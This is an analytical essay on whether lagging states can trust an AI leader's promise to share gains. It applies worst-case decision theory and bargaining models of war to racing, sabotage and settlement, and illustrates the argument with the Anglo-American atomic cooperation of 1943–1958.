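# When promises to share the gains of AI may be broken: worst-case reasoning and the case for preventive action

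## The promised share and how a cautious state weighs it

In a benefit-sharing settlement, the party that leads in AI development promises others a share of the gains, and in return they give up racing or attacking. The leader may be a state or a company. The laggard, the party behind it, may be a rival state, another firm, or a public with no AI programme. If everyone expects the winner of a race for a powerful technology to take everything, everyone has a reason to hurry, neglect safety and perhaps wreck the other side's work. An offer to share removes much of that reason, provided the others believe it.

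The promise is hard to believe because the two sides perform at different times. The laggard gives up its alternatives at the start, while the leader pays later, possibly after it has become too strong for anyone to make it pay. Two older literatures bear on this problem. Decision theorists have worked out how a careful person might choose when nobody can reliably estimate the probability of a danger, and scholars of international relations have worked out why states sometimes fail to reach agreements that both would prefer to fighting.

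In the simplest case, one state leads and another lags. The laggard can accept the promised share and stop competing, race to catch up, or act against the leader's programme by sabotage or armed attack. Racing may end in victory or defeat, and an attack may succeed, fail or start a wider war. Accepting seems to have only one outcome, receiving the share.

### Why a modest share can be enough

The case for accepting the promised share starts from diminishing marginal utility, the principle that each further unit of wealth adds less to a person's well-being than the last. Economists often represent this with a logarithm, under which doubling a person's wealth adds the same amount of well-being whatever the starting point. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2024) applied the principle to rivals who expect AI to expand the world's resources enormously. "Paretotopian" refers to Pareto-preferred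 outcomes, in which at least one party is better off and none is worse off.

Suppose two states each hold half of all resources, and each state's utility is the natural logarithm of its resources. If total resources grow by 50 per cent, a state that keeps an equal share gains 0.41 in utility, while one that grabs 90 per cent gains 0.99, more than twice as much. If total resources grow a thousandfold, the gains are 6.91 and 7.50, so grabbing 90 per cent adds less than a tenth to the gain from an equal share.

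Drexler acknowledges a problem in a note. On a logarithmic scale, the gap between the two shares is 0.59 in both cases, because a logarithm depends only on ratios. He replies that real people would be far keener to double an ordinary income than a vast windfall, so the value of a bigger share depends on where one starts. He therefore limits the argument to a single decision about a very large expansion, and warns that a series of small decisions is a different matter.

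A stronger version of the argument does not need that reply. As the total grows, a loser can forfeit more. Suppose a state can either take half of the thousandfold total for certain or fight for 90 per cent, and that if it loses, it stays at its present level while the rest of the world grows rich. On the logarithmic scale, fighting is worth it only if the chance of winning is above 92 per cent. If the loser would still receive 10 per cent of the total, the required chance falls to 73 per cent and stays there however large the expansion. So a sure share is attractive mainly because a state that fights and loses might get none of the gains.

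Drexler adds that conflict could destroy much of what the rivals are fighting over, and that some wants can be satisfied completely. He concedes that the desire for rank weakens the argument somewhat, and that the value some people place on power over others "remains problematic". He holds that unequal states could still be secure against one another, but leaves the demonstration for elsewhere.

### Risk, ambiguity and the floor

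The 92 per cent in that example depends on the laggard knowing its chances. Decision theorists call a situation risky when the probabilities are known, as with a fair die, and ambiguous when the decision-maker has at most a range of probabilities. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described ambiguous situations in which many reasonable people make choices that don't fit any assignment of probabilities.

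His best-known example uses a single urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather win $100 on red than on black. Most would also rather win $100 on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". These preferences look incoherent, because the first seems to imply that black has a probability below one third and the second that it is above one third. Both popular bets have known odds, one third for red and two thirds for "black or yellow".

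Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1989, turned this pattern into a rule. The decision-maker holds a set C of probability distributions and regards every one of them as possible. The value of an option f is

V(f) = min over all p in C of Σₛ p(s) · u(f(s))

where s runs over the possible states of the world, p(s) is the probability of s, and u(f(s)) is the utility of what f yields in s. In words: work out the expected utility of the option under each distribution in the set, keep the lowest figure, and choose the option whose lowest figure is highest. That lowest figure is the option's floor. Give the $100 prize a utility of 1. The bet on red then has a floor of one third. The bet on black has a floor of zero, since there may be no black balls. "Black or yellow" has a floor of two thirds and "red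 or yellow" a floor of one third, so the rule reproduces both popular choices.

Two of the formula's axioms are distinctive. Under certainty-independence, blending each of two options with the same sure payoff never reverses the preference between them. Under uncertainty aversion, a blend of two equally good options is at least as good as either, because blending can hedge. In the urn, a bet on black or on yellow has no chance of winning in its worst case, but choosing between the two bets by a fair coin toss gives a one-third chance of winning whatever the urn contains. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a decision-maker satisfies these axioms, and more routine conditions such as transitivity, exactly when the formula describes their choices for some utility function and some set C.

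An older, simpler rule goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald. In its plain form, it values each option by its worst possible outcome and ignores probability. All four bets on the urn can end in $0, so the rule ranks them equally. Wald also wrote about problems in which the probability distribution is unknown, and Gilboa and Schmeidler present their axioms as a foundation for his criterion in that setting. Maxmin expected utility is the same as ordinary expected utility if the set C holds a single distribution, and the same as the plain worst-outcome rule if C holds every conceivable distribution. Between these extremes, the result depends on which probabilities a government takes seriously, and sensible governments may disagree about that.

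The leader offers the laggard 2 per cent of the thousandfold total, which would still multiply the laggard's present resources by 40, a gain of 3.69 on the logarithmic scale. Winning the race would bring the 90 per cent share, a gain of 7.50, and losing would bring no gain. The laggard's advisers estimate its chance of winning at between 20 and 70 per cent.

| Way of choosing | Value of a certain fiftieth | Value of racing |
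|---|---|---|
| Expected utility at a best estimate of 50 per cent | 3.69 | 3.75 |
| Maxmin expected utility, chances from 20 to 70 per cent | 3.69 | 1.50 |
| Wald's rule | 3.69 | 0 |

A government that trusts its best estimate narrowly prefers to race, but under either cautious rule it prefers the promised share by a wide margin. On these assumptions, an attack does no better if its worst-case payoff is below 3.69, which is likely when failure could bring retaliation and leave the laggard poorer than it is today.

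Real caution is often milder than this. Ellsberg found that people facing ambiguity choose as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates, without expecting the worst. Xia (2020), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, also cites experiments by the psychologists Chip Heath and Amos Tversky in which people sought out ambiguous bets when they felt competent in the subject. A laggard that is very confident in its engineers might lean towards the race for the same reason.

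### Who enforces the promise

The figure of 3.69 is the same in every row because the table assumes the laggard is certain to receive the promised share. But accepting is also a gamble, because it depends on what the leader does after the laggard has stopped competing. Once the laggard has any doubt about that, the share also has a worst case, and beyond some threshold of doubt, racing or striking has a better one.

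Courts enforce domestic contracts, but no comparable authority enforces promises between states. Those promises hold largely because the other side can retaliate, withhold something or refuse the next deal, and these pressures work only while the promisor remains exposed to others. Writers on AI strategy use the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead so large that no rival or coalition can constrain its holder. A state with far better AI than its rivals does not have this advantage if it is still within reach of their nuclear weapons or dependent on their chip factories, because they can still put pressure on it. A leader with a decisive strategic advantage could keep its promise out of goodwill or principle, but no outsider could compel it to.

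*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gives the standard analysis of this kind of difficulty. Suppose two states can divide $100 by agreement, or fight for the whole sum at a cost of $20 each with even chances of winning. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each state, so both do better under any split that gives each more than $30. Since war always costs something, such a bargain should nearly always exist. Fearon argues that rational governments may still fight because they hide their real strength or resolve. They may also fight because of the commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them will later have reason to break it and nothing can stop it.

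His model of a shift in power shows how this works. Two states divide a stake of 1 in every period, and a payoff one period later counts for, say, nine tenths as much. The rising state would win a war today with a probability of 30 per cent, and from the next period on with a probability of 80 per cent. War costs the declining state 1. Once the rising state is strong, it can demand 90 per cent of the stake in every period, which leaves the declining state just enough that it gains nothing by fighting. Even if the rising state offers the entire stake in the first period to avoid war, accepting is worth only 1.9 to the declining state, while attacking immediately is worth 6. A permanent split that gave the declining state 65 per cent would leave both better off than war, but the rising state cannot commit itself to it. In general, the declining state does better by attacking when δp₂ − p₁ >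 c(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of victory before and after the shift, δ is the weight on the next period and c is the declining state's cost of war.

In the model, distrust arises from the situation, without malice and even when each government knows exactly what the other wants. In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because "it fears the peace it will have to accept", even if it does not expect an invasion. One of his examples is Finland in 1939, which refused to cede some small islands to the Soviet Union partly because it could not trust Stalin not to use the gains to press for more. Fearon writes that fear of growing Russian power made Germany's leaders more willing to risk war in 1914, but that it is hard to argue that this fear alone caused the war. As a possible remedy, he notes that a rising state that can hand over some of the sources of its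 new strength may have an incentive to do so to avoid being attacked.

In the AI case, the leader is the rising state, and its promise can fail in two ways that call for different remedies. Expropriation means the leader withholds the promised share or takes it back. Subordination means the laggard loses its political independence to the leader, whether or not the payments continue. For example, a laggard could receive every instalment on time while the leader dictated its foreign policy and chose its government.

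Drexler's argument applies mostly to expropriation. If the leader also values resources logarithmically, handing over a fiftieth of the total lowers its utility by about 0.02, which is very little compared with its gain, so it has little economic motive to cheat. That is a real reason for hope but not a guarantee, because the leader would still gain slightly by cheating and may want the resources for something other than consumption. The argument offers much less reassurance about subordination. A larger share does not protect a laggard's independence, and subordination gives a leader that wants control over others something that no expansion of resources can. If the agreement covered only money, subordination may not even breach it.

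### Preventive action and pre-emption

Racing, sabotage and armed attack are all preventive when a state undertakes them because it expects its position to worsen. A state acts pre-emptively when it believes an attack is imminent and striking first brings a military advantage. Fearon illustrates pre-emption with two gunslingers. Both would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and without a sheriff neither can safely rely on a truce. States face the same problem when the advantage of striking first outweighs the combined harm war would do to both sides. Fearon doubts that pre-emption often causes wars in this pure form. He thinks preventive motives are more common, and cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that the great-power wars of 1848 to 1918 all began as preventive wars.

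A lagging state that bombs a data centre because it expects the leader to dictate terms to it in five years is acting preventively, even if the leader has no plan to attack anyone. Bombing the same building on evidence of an attack due next week would be pre-emption. Much of the practical difference is time, since a state with five years can still race or bargain for a firmer promise before it decides to strike.

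## When a doubtful promise is worth less than racing or striking

A laggard that accepts a benefit-sharing settlement faces two possible outcomes, because the leader may keep its promise or break it. Let u be the value to the laggard of the promised share, and e the value of what remains if the leader breaks its word. The laggard can't settle on one figure for k, the chance that the leader will keep its promise. It believes only that k lies somewhere between a low figure kL and a high figure kH. At any given k, accepting is worth e + k(u − e), since the laggard gets at least e and gains the difference between u and e if the leader pays. This sum is smallest when k is smallest, so under maxmin expected utility the settlement's floor is

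e + kL(u − e).

The high figure kH drops out altogether.

The same steps give the floor of an armed attack or an act of sabotage. Let w be the value of a strike that works, d the value of one that fails, and q the chance of success, which the laggard's planners put at no less than qL. The strike's floor is

d + qL(w − d).

A government that follows maxmin expected utility strikes if this is the higher of the two floors, which happens when

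kL < [d + qL(w − d) − e] / (u − e).

### A worked case

Suppose the promised share is worth 80 to the laggard, a broken promise 5, a successful strike 70 and a failed strike 0. The laggard thinks the chance that the leader will keep its promise is between 0.1 and 0.95, and the chance that a strike would succeed is between 0.3 and 0.7. These numbers, like all those that follow, are illustrative. Real estimates of the odds of sabotage belong in a discussion of the proposal to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance.

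| Chances used | Value of settling | Value of striking |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoints (k = 0.525, q = 0.5) | 44.4 | 35 |
| Lowest figures (k = 0.1, q = 0.3) | 12.5 | 21 |
| Lowest figures, if a strike might have only a 0.1 chance | 12.5 | 7 |

At the midpoints, the laggard does better to settle. If it compares the floors, it strikes instead, although the offer and the leader are the same. The threshold for kL is 16/75, or about 0.21, so a laggard that was sure of at least a 22 per cent chance of payment would accept. It would also settle if its planners admitted that a strike might have only a 10 per cent chance of success, because the strike's floor would fall to 7. If the lowest chance of success is below about 7 per cent, no amount of distrust justifies a strike on these values, because even a promise that the leader was certain to break would be worth 5, which is more than the strike's floor.

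A leader whose word is in serious doubt gains little by promising more money, and much more by making sure the laggard would remain viable if the promise were broken. When kL is 0.1, the settlement's floor is one tenth of the promised share plus nine tenths of e, what the laggard has left after a broken promise. Doubling the promised share from 80 to 160 raises the floor only to 20.5, just short of the strike's 21. Raising e from 5 to 15 instead, with the share still at 80, raises the floor to 21.5, which is enough to make the laggard settle.

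The value of e also depends on whether the laggard expects expropriation or subordination. A laggard that expects to lose its payments but keep its army, its trade and its own government might put e at 30 or 40, which would be well above the strike's floor before any promise is counted. A laggard that expects the leader to choose its rulers will put e near the bottom of the scale, so the two governments could choose differently even if they agreed on every probability.

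### Caution about both options

The reversal depends on judging both options by the same standard. A government could easily ask its intelligence service for every way in which the leader might cheat, but ask its generals only how well an operation would probably go. It would then compare the settlement's floor of 12.5 with the strike's midpoint value of 35, and the threshold for kL would rise from 0.21 to 0.40. A laggard that was certain of at least a 35 per cent chance of payment would then strike, although it would settle if it judged both options by their worst cases. The opposite mistake is to combine a best estimate of the leader's good faith with a worst case for war. This compares 44.4 for the settlement with 21 for the strike, and makes the settlement look far safer than it is.

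Even a consistent procedure favours the strike here only because the laggard is much less sure about the leader than about its own weapons. The range for k extends 0.425 on either side of its midpoint, and the range for q only 0.2. If the laggard were equally unsure about both, so that each range extended h on either side, the settlement's floor would be 44.4 − 75h and the strike's 35 − 70h. The settlement would stay ahead at every h up to 0.5, where the strike's lowest chance of success reaches zero. On these values, general uncertainty about the future does not lead a cautious government to choose war. To prefer the strike, it has to believe that it can put a firm lower limit on the chance of success of a secret operation it has never tried, against defences it can only partly observe, but almost no lower limit on the conduct of a government it has dealt with for decades. The argument for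 striking is most open to challenge on this point, though the belief may sometimes be reasonable, since the leader's conduct after it gains a decisive strategic advantage has no precedent to go by.

Planners may also be too trusting of two entries for the strike, the value of failure and the value of success. If a failed attack brought retaliation, d might be well below zero, and at any value worse than about −12 the strike's floor is lower than the settlement's. The value of success is doubtful because a strike may not solve the underlying problem. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that the usual theory of wars that begin because a rising state can't bind itself does not explain how fighting would remove the difficulty, short of destroying one side. The same objection applies to a strike on a data centre. If the leader can rebuild in two years, the laggard gains only two years and then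 faces the same choice, perhaps with an angrier opponent. In the worked case, a successful strike has to be worth at least 42 for its floor to match the settlement's, and a short delay may well be worth less than that.

The chances may also be linked. Suppose half of the laggard's advisers think the leader has put its whole programme into a few giant data centres, which would be easy to hit but would soon make it dominant, so they put k at 0.1 and q at 0.7. The other half think the programme is dispersed and slow, which makes it hard to hit and keeps the leader dependent on others for longer, so they put k at 0.95 and q at 0.3. The floors are again 12.5 and 21, because Gilboa and Schmeidler's formula takes the minimum for each option separately, even though no adviser believes both that k is 0.1 and that q is 0.3.

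In that situation, a blend has a better worst case than either option alone. Choosing between settling and striking by a fair coin toss is worth 30.8 if the first group is right and 48.6 if the second group is, so its worst case is well above 21. Governments do not decide on war by coin toss, but a laggard could get some of the same protection by accepting payments while keeping enough engineers and computing power to resume the race. The leader might not pay for this, since it hoped to buy an end to the competition.

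### The laggard's other alternative

Racing is simpler to compare with settling, because a laggard that races and loses is in much the same position as one that settles and is cheated. Both face a dominant leader with nothing to enforce a claim. Give both outcomes the value e, let W be the value of winning, and let rL be the lowest chance of winning that the laggard takes seriously. The race has a floor of e + rL(W − e), so a cautious laggard races when

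rL(W − e) > kL(u − e).

If winning is worth only slightly more than the promised share, the two brackets nearly cancel, and the laggard can simply compare its lowest chance of winning with the lowest chance that the leader pays. Diminishing marginal utility can make the brackets nearly equal. In the earlier example of a thousandfold expansion, half of the total was worth 6.91 on the logarithmic scale and nine tenths was worth 7.50. A laggard that put its chance of winning at no less than 20 per cent would accept the promise of half if it was sure that the chance of payment was at least 22 per cent.

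The laggard needs more trust to accept the offer of a fiftieth, which is worth 3.69 if paid. Racing has a worst-case value of 1.50 in this case, so the laggard must be sure that the chance of payment is at least 41 per cent before it gives up the race. Under maxmin expected utility, a certain fiftieth beat racing by a wide margin, but that advantage disappears once the chance of payment might be as low as 40 per cent.

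Settling can become the better choice if a race can end in something worse than defeat. If W and u are both 80, e is 5 and rL is 0.2, the race has a floor of 20, against 12.5 for a settlement with kL at 0.1. Suppose that racing in haste also creates a chance of a disastrous accident, valued at −100, which a settlement would avoid. If that chance might be more than about 6 per cent, the laggard does better to settle, even with a leader it deeply distrusts. But if the leader will build the dangerous system at the same speed whatever the laggard does, the laggard faces the accident either way and has no such reason to stop racing.

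### Why Wald's rule points the other way

Worst-case reasoning can justify a preventive attack, but more pessimism does not always strengthen the case for one. Under Wald's plain rule, a government settles whenever a failed strike is worse than subordination. The worst outcome of settling is e, here 5, and the worst outcome of striking is d, here 0, so the government settles even if the leader is almost certain to cheat and the strike is almost certain to work.

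Under the worst-case rule, racing never ranks above settling. If the worst outcome of a race is losing and ending up with e, the two options rank equally. If racing could also lead to an accident, a war or a large expense that settling would avoid, the laggard settles.

The formulas above give the same results when the ranges are wide enough that kL, qL and rL are all zero. Ambiguity therefore favours a strike only in a middle region, where the laggard is very uncertain about the leader's conduct but not about its own military prospects.

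The exception is a government that would rather fail than submit. If it values d above e, then under Wald's rule it should strike even if the promise is 99 per cent reliable. Such a ranking need not be fanatical. Fearon mentions Finland and the Chechens as smaller parties that might choose to fight a losing war against a larger one to gain a reputation for being hard to subjugate. If that reputation is worth having afterwards, it raises the value of a failed strike. Much of a dispute over worst cases may therefore be about which of two bad outcomes is worse, which estimates of probability cannot settle.

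### How much a rising leader can credibly promise

So far the chance that the leader keeps its word has been a matter of opinion, but *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) offers a way to derive it from the balance of power. As in Fearon's model, two parties divide a benefit in every period, neither can bind itself to a future division, and their chances of winning a war shift over time. In Powell's version, fighting locks in an expected share of all future benefits but destroys some of them.

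If a benefit is worth 1 per period and each period counts for four fifths as much as the one before it, the whole stream is worth 5, of which future periods account for 4. In this example, a war would destroy 15 per cent of the stream. The laggard would have a 50 per cent chance of winning a war now, but only a 10 per cent chance from the next period on.

If the laggard fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 0.85 × 5 = 2.125. Next period the leader could expect 0.9 × 0.85 × 5 = 3.825 from fighting, so it will never accept less than that from an agreement. That leaves the laggard at most 1.175 of the 5 then available, which is worth 0.8 × 1.175 = 0.94 today. Even if the leader also hands over the entire first-period benefit of 1, it can credibly offer at most 1.94. The laggard therefore fights, although the war destroys benefits worth 0.75 that the two could have shared.

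Powell states the general condition in terms of power and surplus. Write M₁ and M₂ for what the leader and the laggard can each secure by fighting, B for the total value of the benefits, and δ for the weight on the next period. Bargaining fails when

δM₁(next period) − M₁(now) > B − [M₁(now) + M₂(now)].

The left side measures how fast the leader's power is growing, and the right side measures what the two would save by not fighting. In the example, the left side is 0.935 and the right side is 0.75. If the shift were slower, and the laggard's odds fell only to 0.2, the leader could credibly offer 2.28 and the peace would hold.

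The figure of 1.94 is also an upper limit, because it assumes that the leader concedes everything it could not win by force. In Fearon's model, the stronger side dictates all later terms and concedes only enough to prevent a war. The result depends heavily on which assumption applies and on how one counts the cost of war.

| Cost of war | Value of fighting now | Most the leader can credibly give | Settlement if the leader dictates later terms |
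|---|---|---|---|
| War destroys 15 per cent of the benefits | 2.125 | 1.94 | 1.34 |
| War costs each side a flat 0.15 per period | 1.75 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

With the flat cost, the laggard would gain nothing by fighting later, because the cost of 0.15 exceeds the value of its chance of winning. A leader that dictates terms can then leave it with nothing after the first period, so the settlement is worth 1.0 to the laggard, against 1.75 for an immediate war. With the same odds and costs, a leader that conceded up to its own limit could offer 2.0 and keep the peace. The laggard's choice can therefore depend on whether it keeps any bargaining power once it is weak. A leader with a decisive strategic advantage would probably set the terms.

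Powell's limit implies that a promise can be credible even to a laggard with no chance of winning. If crushing the laggard would destroy 15 per cent of the benefits, the leader would be no worse off conceding up to 0.15 in each period, so a promise of a fiftieth would lie well within the limit. The promise fails only if the leader would lose less by taking the share back than the share is worth. If an AI system let the leader coerce the laggard with almost no losses, the promise would fail, and the credible offer would shrink to the first period's benefit.

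Fearon adds that the laggard has a commitment problem too. If it could bind itself to fight later rather than accept harsher terms, its bargaining power would not fall and it would have no need to attack now. But once it is weak, fighting would hurt it more than giving in, and the leader knows this.

The same condition applies to settlements that themselves shift power. A laggard that closes its AI programme in return for payments makes this kind of concession, because it gives up the capability that made the leader want a deal. Powell describes an earlier result of Fearon's in which two states never fight over territory that is itself a source of strength, as long as each concession changes the odds of winning a war only slightly. The rising state keeps asking for a little more, but never enough to provoke the other side into fighting. If war destroys a fixed fraction of the benefits, as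 Powell assumes, fighting requires a sudden jump in those odds, of about 18 percentage points when the fraction is 15 per cent. Closing a programme in small stages could therefore be safer than closing it overnight. This would avoid war, but the laggard might still do badly, because in Fearon's version each offer leaves the weaker side no better off than if it had fought.

A laggard might object that political independence can't be divided, so no share of it could compensate for subordination. Powell rejects indivisibility as a separate cause of war. If two states had even chances of winning a war over an indivisible prize, both would do better to draw lots for it with the same chances and avoid the destruction of war. The obstacle is that the loser of the draw could refuse to hand over the prize and fight anyway. This problem would be acute with AI, since the loser would have to submit to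 a power that it could still hope to stop.

These models have no ambiguity. Everyone knows the odds, and the leader is certain to break any promise beyond the credible limit. A laggard's wide range for k may partly reflect doubt about where that limit lies, and partly hope that the leader has scruples the model leaves out.

### Racing at an expected loss

A rational state may also race when it expects to lose by doing so. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two states that compete to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can perform any cognitive task a human can. The state that deploys first pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe, and the first state receives a prize V, minus a share S that goes to the other. With probability 1 − π the system is not safe, and both states suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them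 D. Deploying first is worth

(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and coming second is worth

SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same whether a state deploys first or second, so it cancels when the state compares the two. If the cost is 10, the prize is 100, the chance of safety is even, a catastrophe means a loss of 200 and there is no sharing, then deploying first is worth −60 and coming second is worth −100. Each state would rather lose 60 than 100, so each rushes to be first. If the loss from a catastrophe were 2,000, the two values would be −960 and −1,000, still 40 apart.

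Tan calls the range of prizes in which this happens the "suicide region". With these numbers it runs from 20, above which deploying first beats coming second, to 220, above which deploying has a positive value. A bigger catastrophe raises only the upper end, so the region widens. Fear of catastrophe can even hasten deployment. If each state thinks its own system has a 50 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 40 per cent, coming second is worth −120, and the incentive to go first rises from 40 to 60. Tan concludes that a serious accident short of catastrophe would not by itself slow such a race.

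Much of this depends on which outcomes Tan compares. In the example, if neither state deploys, both get zero, which is better than −60 or −100. He leaves that outcome out of his threshold because he models a race already under way and treats the rival's acceleration as the default. He contrasts his result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, in which the two sides choose whether to race at all. In that model, mutual restraint is stable once the loss from a misaligned system exceeds the advantage of moving first. The two models differ mainly in whether a state can still influence its rival's decision. A laggard that thinks it can should not treat the danger of catastrophe as fixed. Reducing that danger then gives it an additional reason to settle, which it would not have in a race without accidents.

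Sharing the prize, one of Tan's remedies, prevents the race only to the extent that the states believe the promise. If the first state had to pass on half the prize, deploying first would be worth −85 and coming second −75, so neither would want to hurry. But Tan assumes that the winner pays. Suppose instead that each state expects payment with probability k. With the prize at 100, a promised half removes the incentive to rush only if k is at least 0.8. When k is 0.5, the lower end of the region is a prize of 40, and when k is 0.1, it is about 22, almost where it was with no sharing.

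Tan's states maximise expected value and know the odds, so their haste does not come from caution about ambiguity. Adding such caution helps little. If the chance that the system is safe might be as low as 0.2, the worst-case expected value of both options falls, but the catastrophe lowers both equally and still cancels out. The lower end of the region rises from 20 to 50, so both states still rush for a prize of 100. They hold back only under Wald's rule, because the worst outcome is −210 for deploying first and −200 for coming second. Both figures include the catastrophe, so the difference is just the 10 that deployment costs.

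Better information would not necessarily calm such a race either. Tan argues that monitoring would calm it while both states were far from success, because each could see that it had time. But near the end, if the state that was behind saw that its rival was about to succeed, it might deploy an unsafe system in self-defence. He therefore recommends pairing verification with a share of the prize.

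### What a critic of maxmin would reject

A critic could accept the arithmetic in the worked case but reject the decision rule, because it makes the decision depend entirely on the lowest estimate that someone involved refuses to rule out, which is also the one with the least evidence behind it. A laggard that puts the chance of payment between 0.1 and 0.95 and one that puts it between 0.1 and 0.2 both reach a floor of 12.5 and strike, although the first has far better reason to trust the leader. An official who wants a strike need only argue that the chance of payment could be as low as 10 per cent but the chance of military success could not.

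A deeper objection is that the rule makes people respond oddly to new information. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, deny that the choices Ellsberg described are rational responses to ambiguity. They argue that accepting these choices as rational leads to avoiding information and being swayed by irrelevant sunk costs, which most economists would consider absurd.

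Ellsberg's urn can illustrate both problems. A person who follows maxmin expected utility prefers the bet on "black or yellow" to the one on "red or yellow". Suppose someone draws a ball and offers to tell her for free whether it is yellow before she chooses. If it is yellow, both bets pay. If it isn't, she is in effect choosing between black and red. Once she updates each distribution in her set, the minimum probability is zero for black and one third for red, so she chooses red. If she foresees this, she would pay not to learn whether the ball is yellow, because the information would lead her to choose "red or yellow", the bet she currently likes less.

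She could avoid this problem by deciding beforehand to choose black whatever she hears. But then she would choose black where a person who never had a stake in yellow would choose red, even though her stake in yellow has already lost and nothing else separates them. A laggard that reasoned in either way might turn down free information about the leader's plans, or base its next policy on one it had abandoned, and would have trouble defending that to its own citizens.

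Defenders reply that a single best estimate can be falsely precise. Nobody knows the chance that a government with unprecedented power will keep a promise made ten years earlier, and calling it 52.5 per cent because that is the middle of a range adds no knowledge. *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) surveys several ways to model beliefs that a single probability distribution can't capture. Someone may agree that the laggard's doubt is real and still think the lowest figure in the range is a poor guide to action.

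A laggard can still have reason to act preventively if it maximises expected utility instead of following maxmin. If a strike has an even chance of working, such a laggard strikes once its best estimate of k falls below 0.40. The states in the models of Fearon, Powell and Tan all maximise expected utility, and some of them fight or race even though they know every probability exactly.

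## Britain and the American atomic promise, 1943–1958

Britain and the United States combined their work on the atomic bomb in 1943. By the end of 1946 the United States had shut Britain out, even though the two were close allies and the promises were in writing. Many of the once-secret papers are now public, so historians can follow in detail how the leading country dropped a partner it no longer needed.

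### What Britain contributed and what it could expect

Britain had the first research project to design an atomic bomb. In March 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two émigré scientists at Birmingham University, showed that a bomb would need far less uranium than scientists had thought. The British Academy's *Chronology* of British nuclear policy lists the steps that followed. In July 1941, a government committee judged the bomb practicable. A year later Sir John Anderson, the responsible minister, advised Winston Churchill that Britain had to move its design work and staff to the United States because of the project's scale and cost. The first of 19 British scientists reached Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, in December 1943.

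The move left Britain with expertise but no factories. Kenneth Younger, a Foreign Office minister, told the House of Commons that British scientists had learned a great deal in North America, but that Britain could not use their knowledge quickly after the war because it had not developed production facilities at home (Hansard, 1951).

Churchill and President Franklin Roosevelt signed the Quebec Agreement on 19 August 1943. The text in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943) committed the two countries never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else without the other's consent. They would exchange scientific research fully, but would share information on the design and operation of large plants only as far as seemed necessary or desirable to finish the project as early as possible. The agreement gave Britain no clear claim, once the bomb existed, to the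 engineering knowledge it would need most.

The fourth clause let the leader decide the laggard's share of the gains. Because the United States carried most of the burden of production, Britain left the terms for any post-war industrial or commercial advantages to the US President. Churchill gave up any interest in these advantages beyond what the President considered "fair and just and in harmony with the economic welfare of the world".

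Churchill defended this clause in 1954, when he was prime minister again. He told the Commons that he had been sure a monopoly of commercial atomic energy would never be in America's interest (Hansard, 1954). A week later he said the clause covered only advantages that the Americans derived from their own research, plant and spending, and had never stopped Britain from developing atomic energy with its own resources (Hansard, 1954). But the text covers "any" post-war industrial or commercial advantages, without that limit.

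The Hyde Park aide-mémoire, a written note of a conversation between Roosevelt and Churchill in September 1944, was more generous. The text in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), which uses the code name for the bomb project, provides for full military and commercial collaboration after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". On paper, neither country could end the partnership by itself. By August 1945, however, Roosevelt was dead and Churchill had lost an election.

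### How the exchange ended

In November 1945 Roosevelt's successor, Harry Truman, signed a memorandum with the new British prime minister, Clement Attlee, and the Canadian prime minister, calling for "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. Little cooperation followed, according to Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, an internal State Department summary. American officials objected that the United Nations Charter would oblige them to register a new agreement, and that publicity might harm the talks on international control of atomic energy. They also worried about sending plutonium technology to a country so exposed to attack. Negotiations stopped in the spring of 1946.

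Attlee protested to Truman that Britain had given up its own atomic projects during the war and was now entitled to help with new ones. He also complained that the Americans cooperated on raw materials, which benefited them, but much less in areas that would benefit Britain. Truman replied that he had understood "full and effective cooperation" to cover only basic science, and that nobody had told him it meant help building a plutonium reactor.

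In August 1946, Congress passed the McMahon Act, which prohibited sharing nuclear information with any other country. Attlee told the Commons in 1954 that the Truman administration had been fully prepared to honour the agreements until the Act prevented it. Arneson's account suggests otherwise, because Truman had already refused the information Britain most wanted. The Act turned Truman's refusal into a legal ban, which a friendlier president could not lift without Congress.

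Few of the people who wrote the law knew what Roosevelt had promised. Churchill showed the Quebec Agreement to Senator Brien McMahon, the Act's sponsor, at the British Embassy in Washington on 8 January 1952, a date he gave in Hansard (1954). By Churchill's account, McMahon replied that there would have been no Act if he and his colleagues had seen the document in time. A few weeks later McMahon said publicly that nobody had told his Senate committee the nature of the agreements when it was writing the law.

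McMahon's public statement confirms the ignorance, but it does not show that knowledge would have changed the law. Two other senators, Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper, did learn of the Quebec Agreement and disliked it. *Memorandum of Conversation*, a note Forrestal wrote as US defence secretary in November 1947, records that they had known of it for some time and that the State Department planned to scrap the clause requiring British consent to use the bomb. Vandenberg added that he would propose conditions on long-term aid to Britain if the department failed. The senators objected to the consent clause, so a fully informed Congress might have removed only that clause and kept the exchange of information, or it might have ended both.

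Britain could not have enforced the agreements. Neither country's legislature had ratified them, and no court had the power to hear a British complaint. Churchill told the Commons that on atomic matters Britain had "no means of compelling" the Americans "if their law forbids it". The agreements were also secret. Attlee recalled that even the British War Cabinet had heard only that some agreement existed. London would not publish the text without American consent, and in 1951 Truman asked Churchill not to press for publication. The secrecy protected the United States from embarrassment, since the public could not blame it for breaking a promise they had never heard of.

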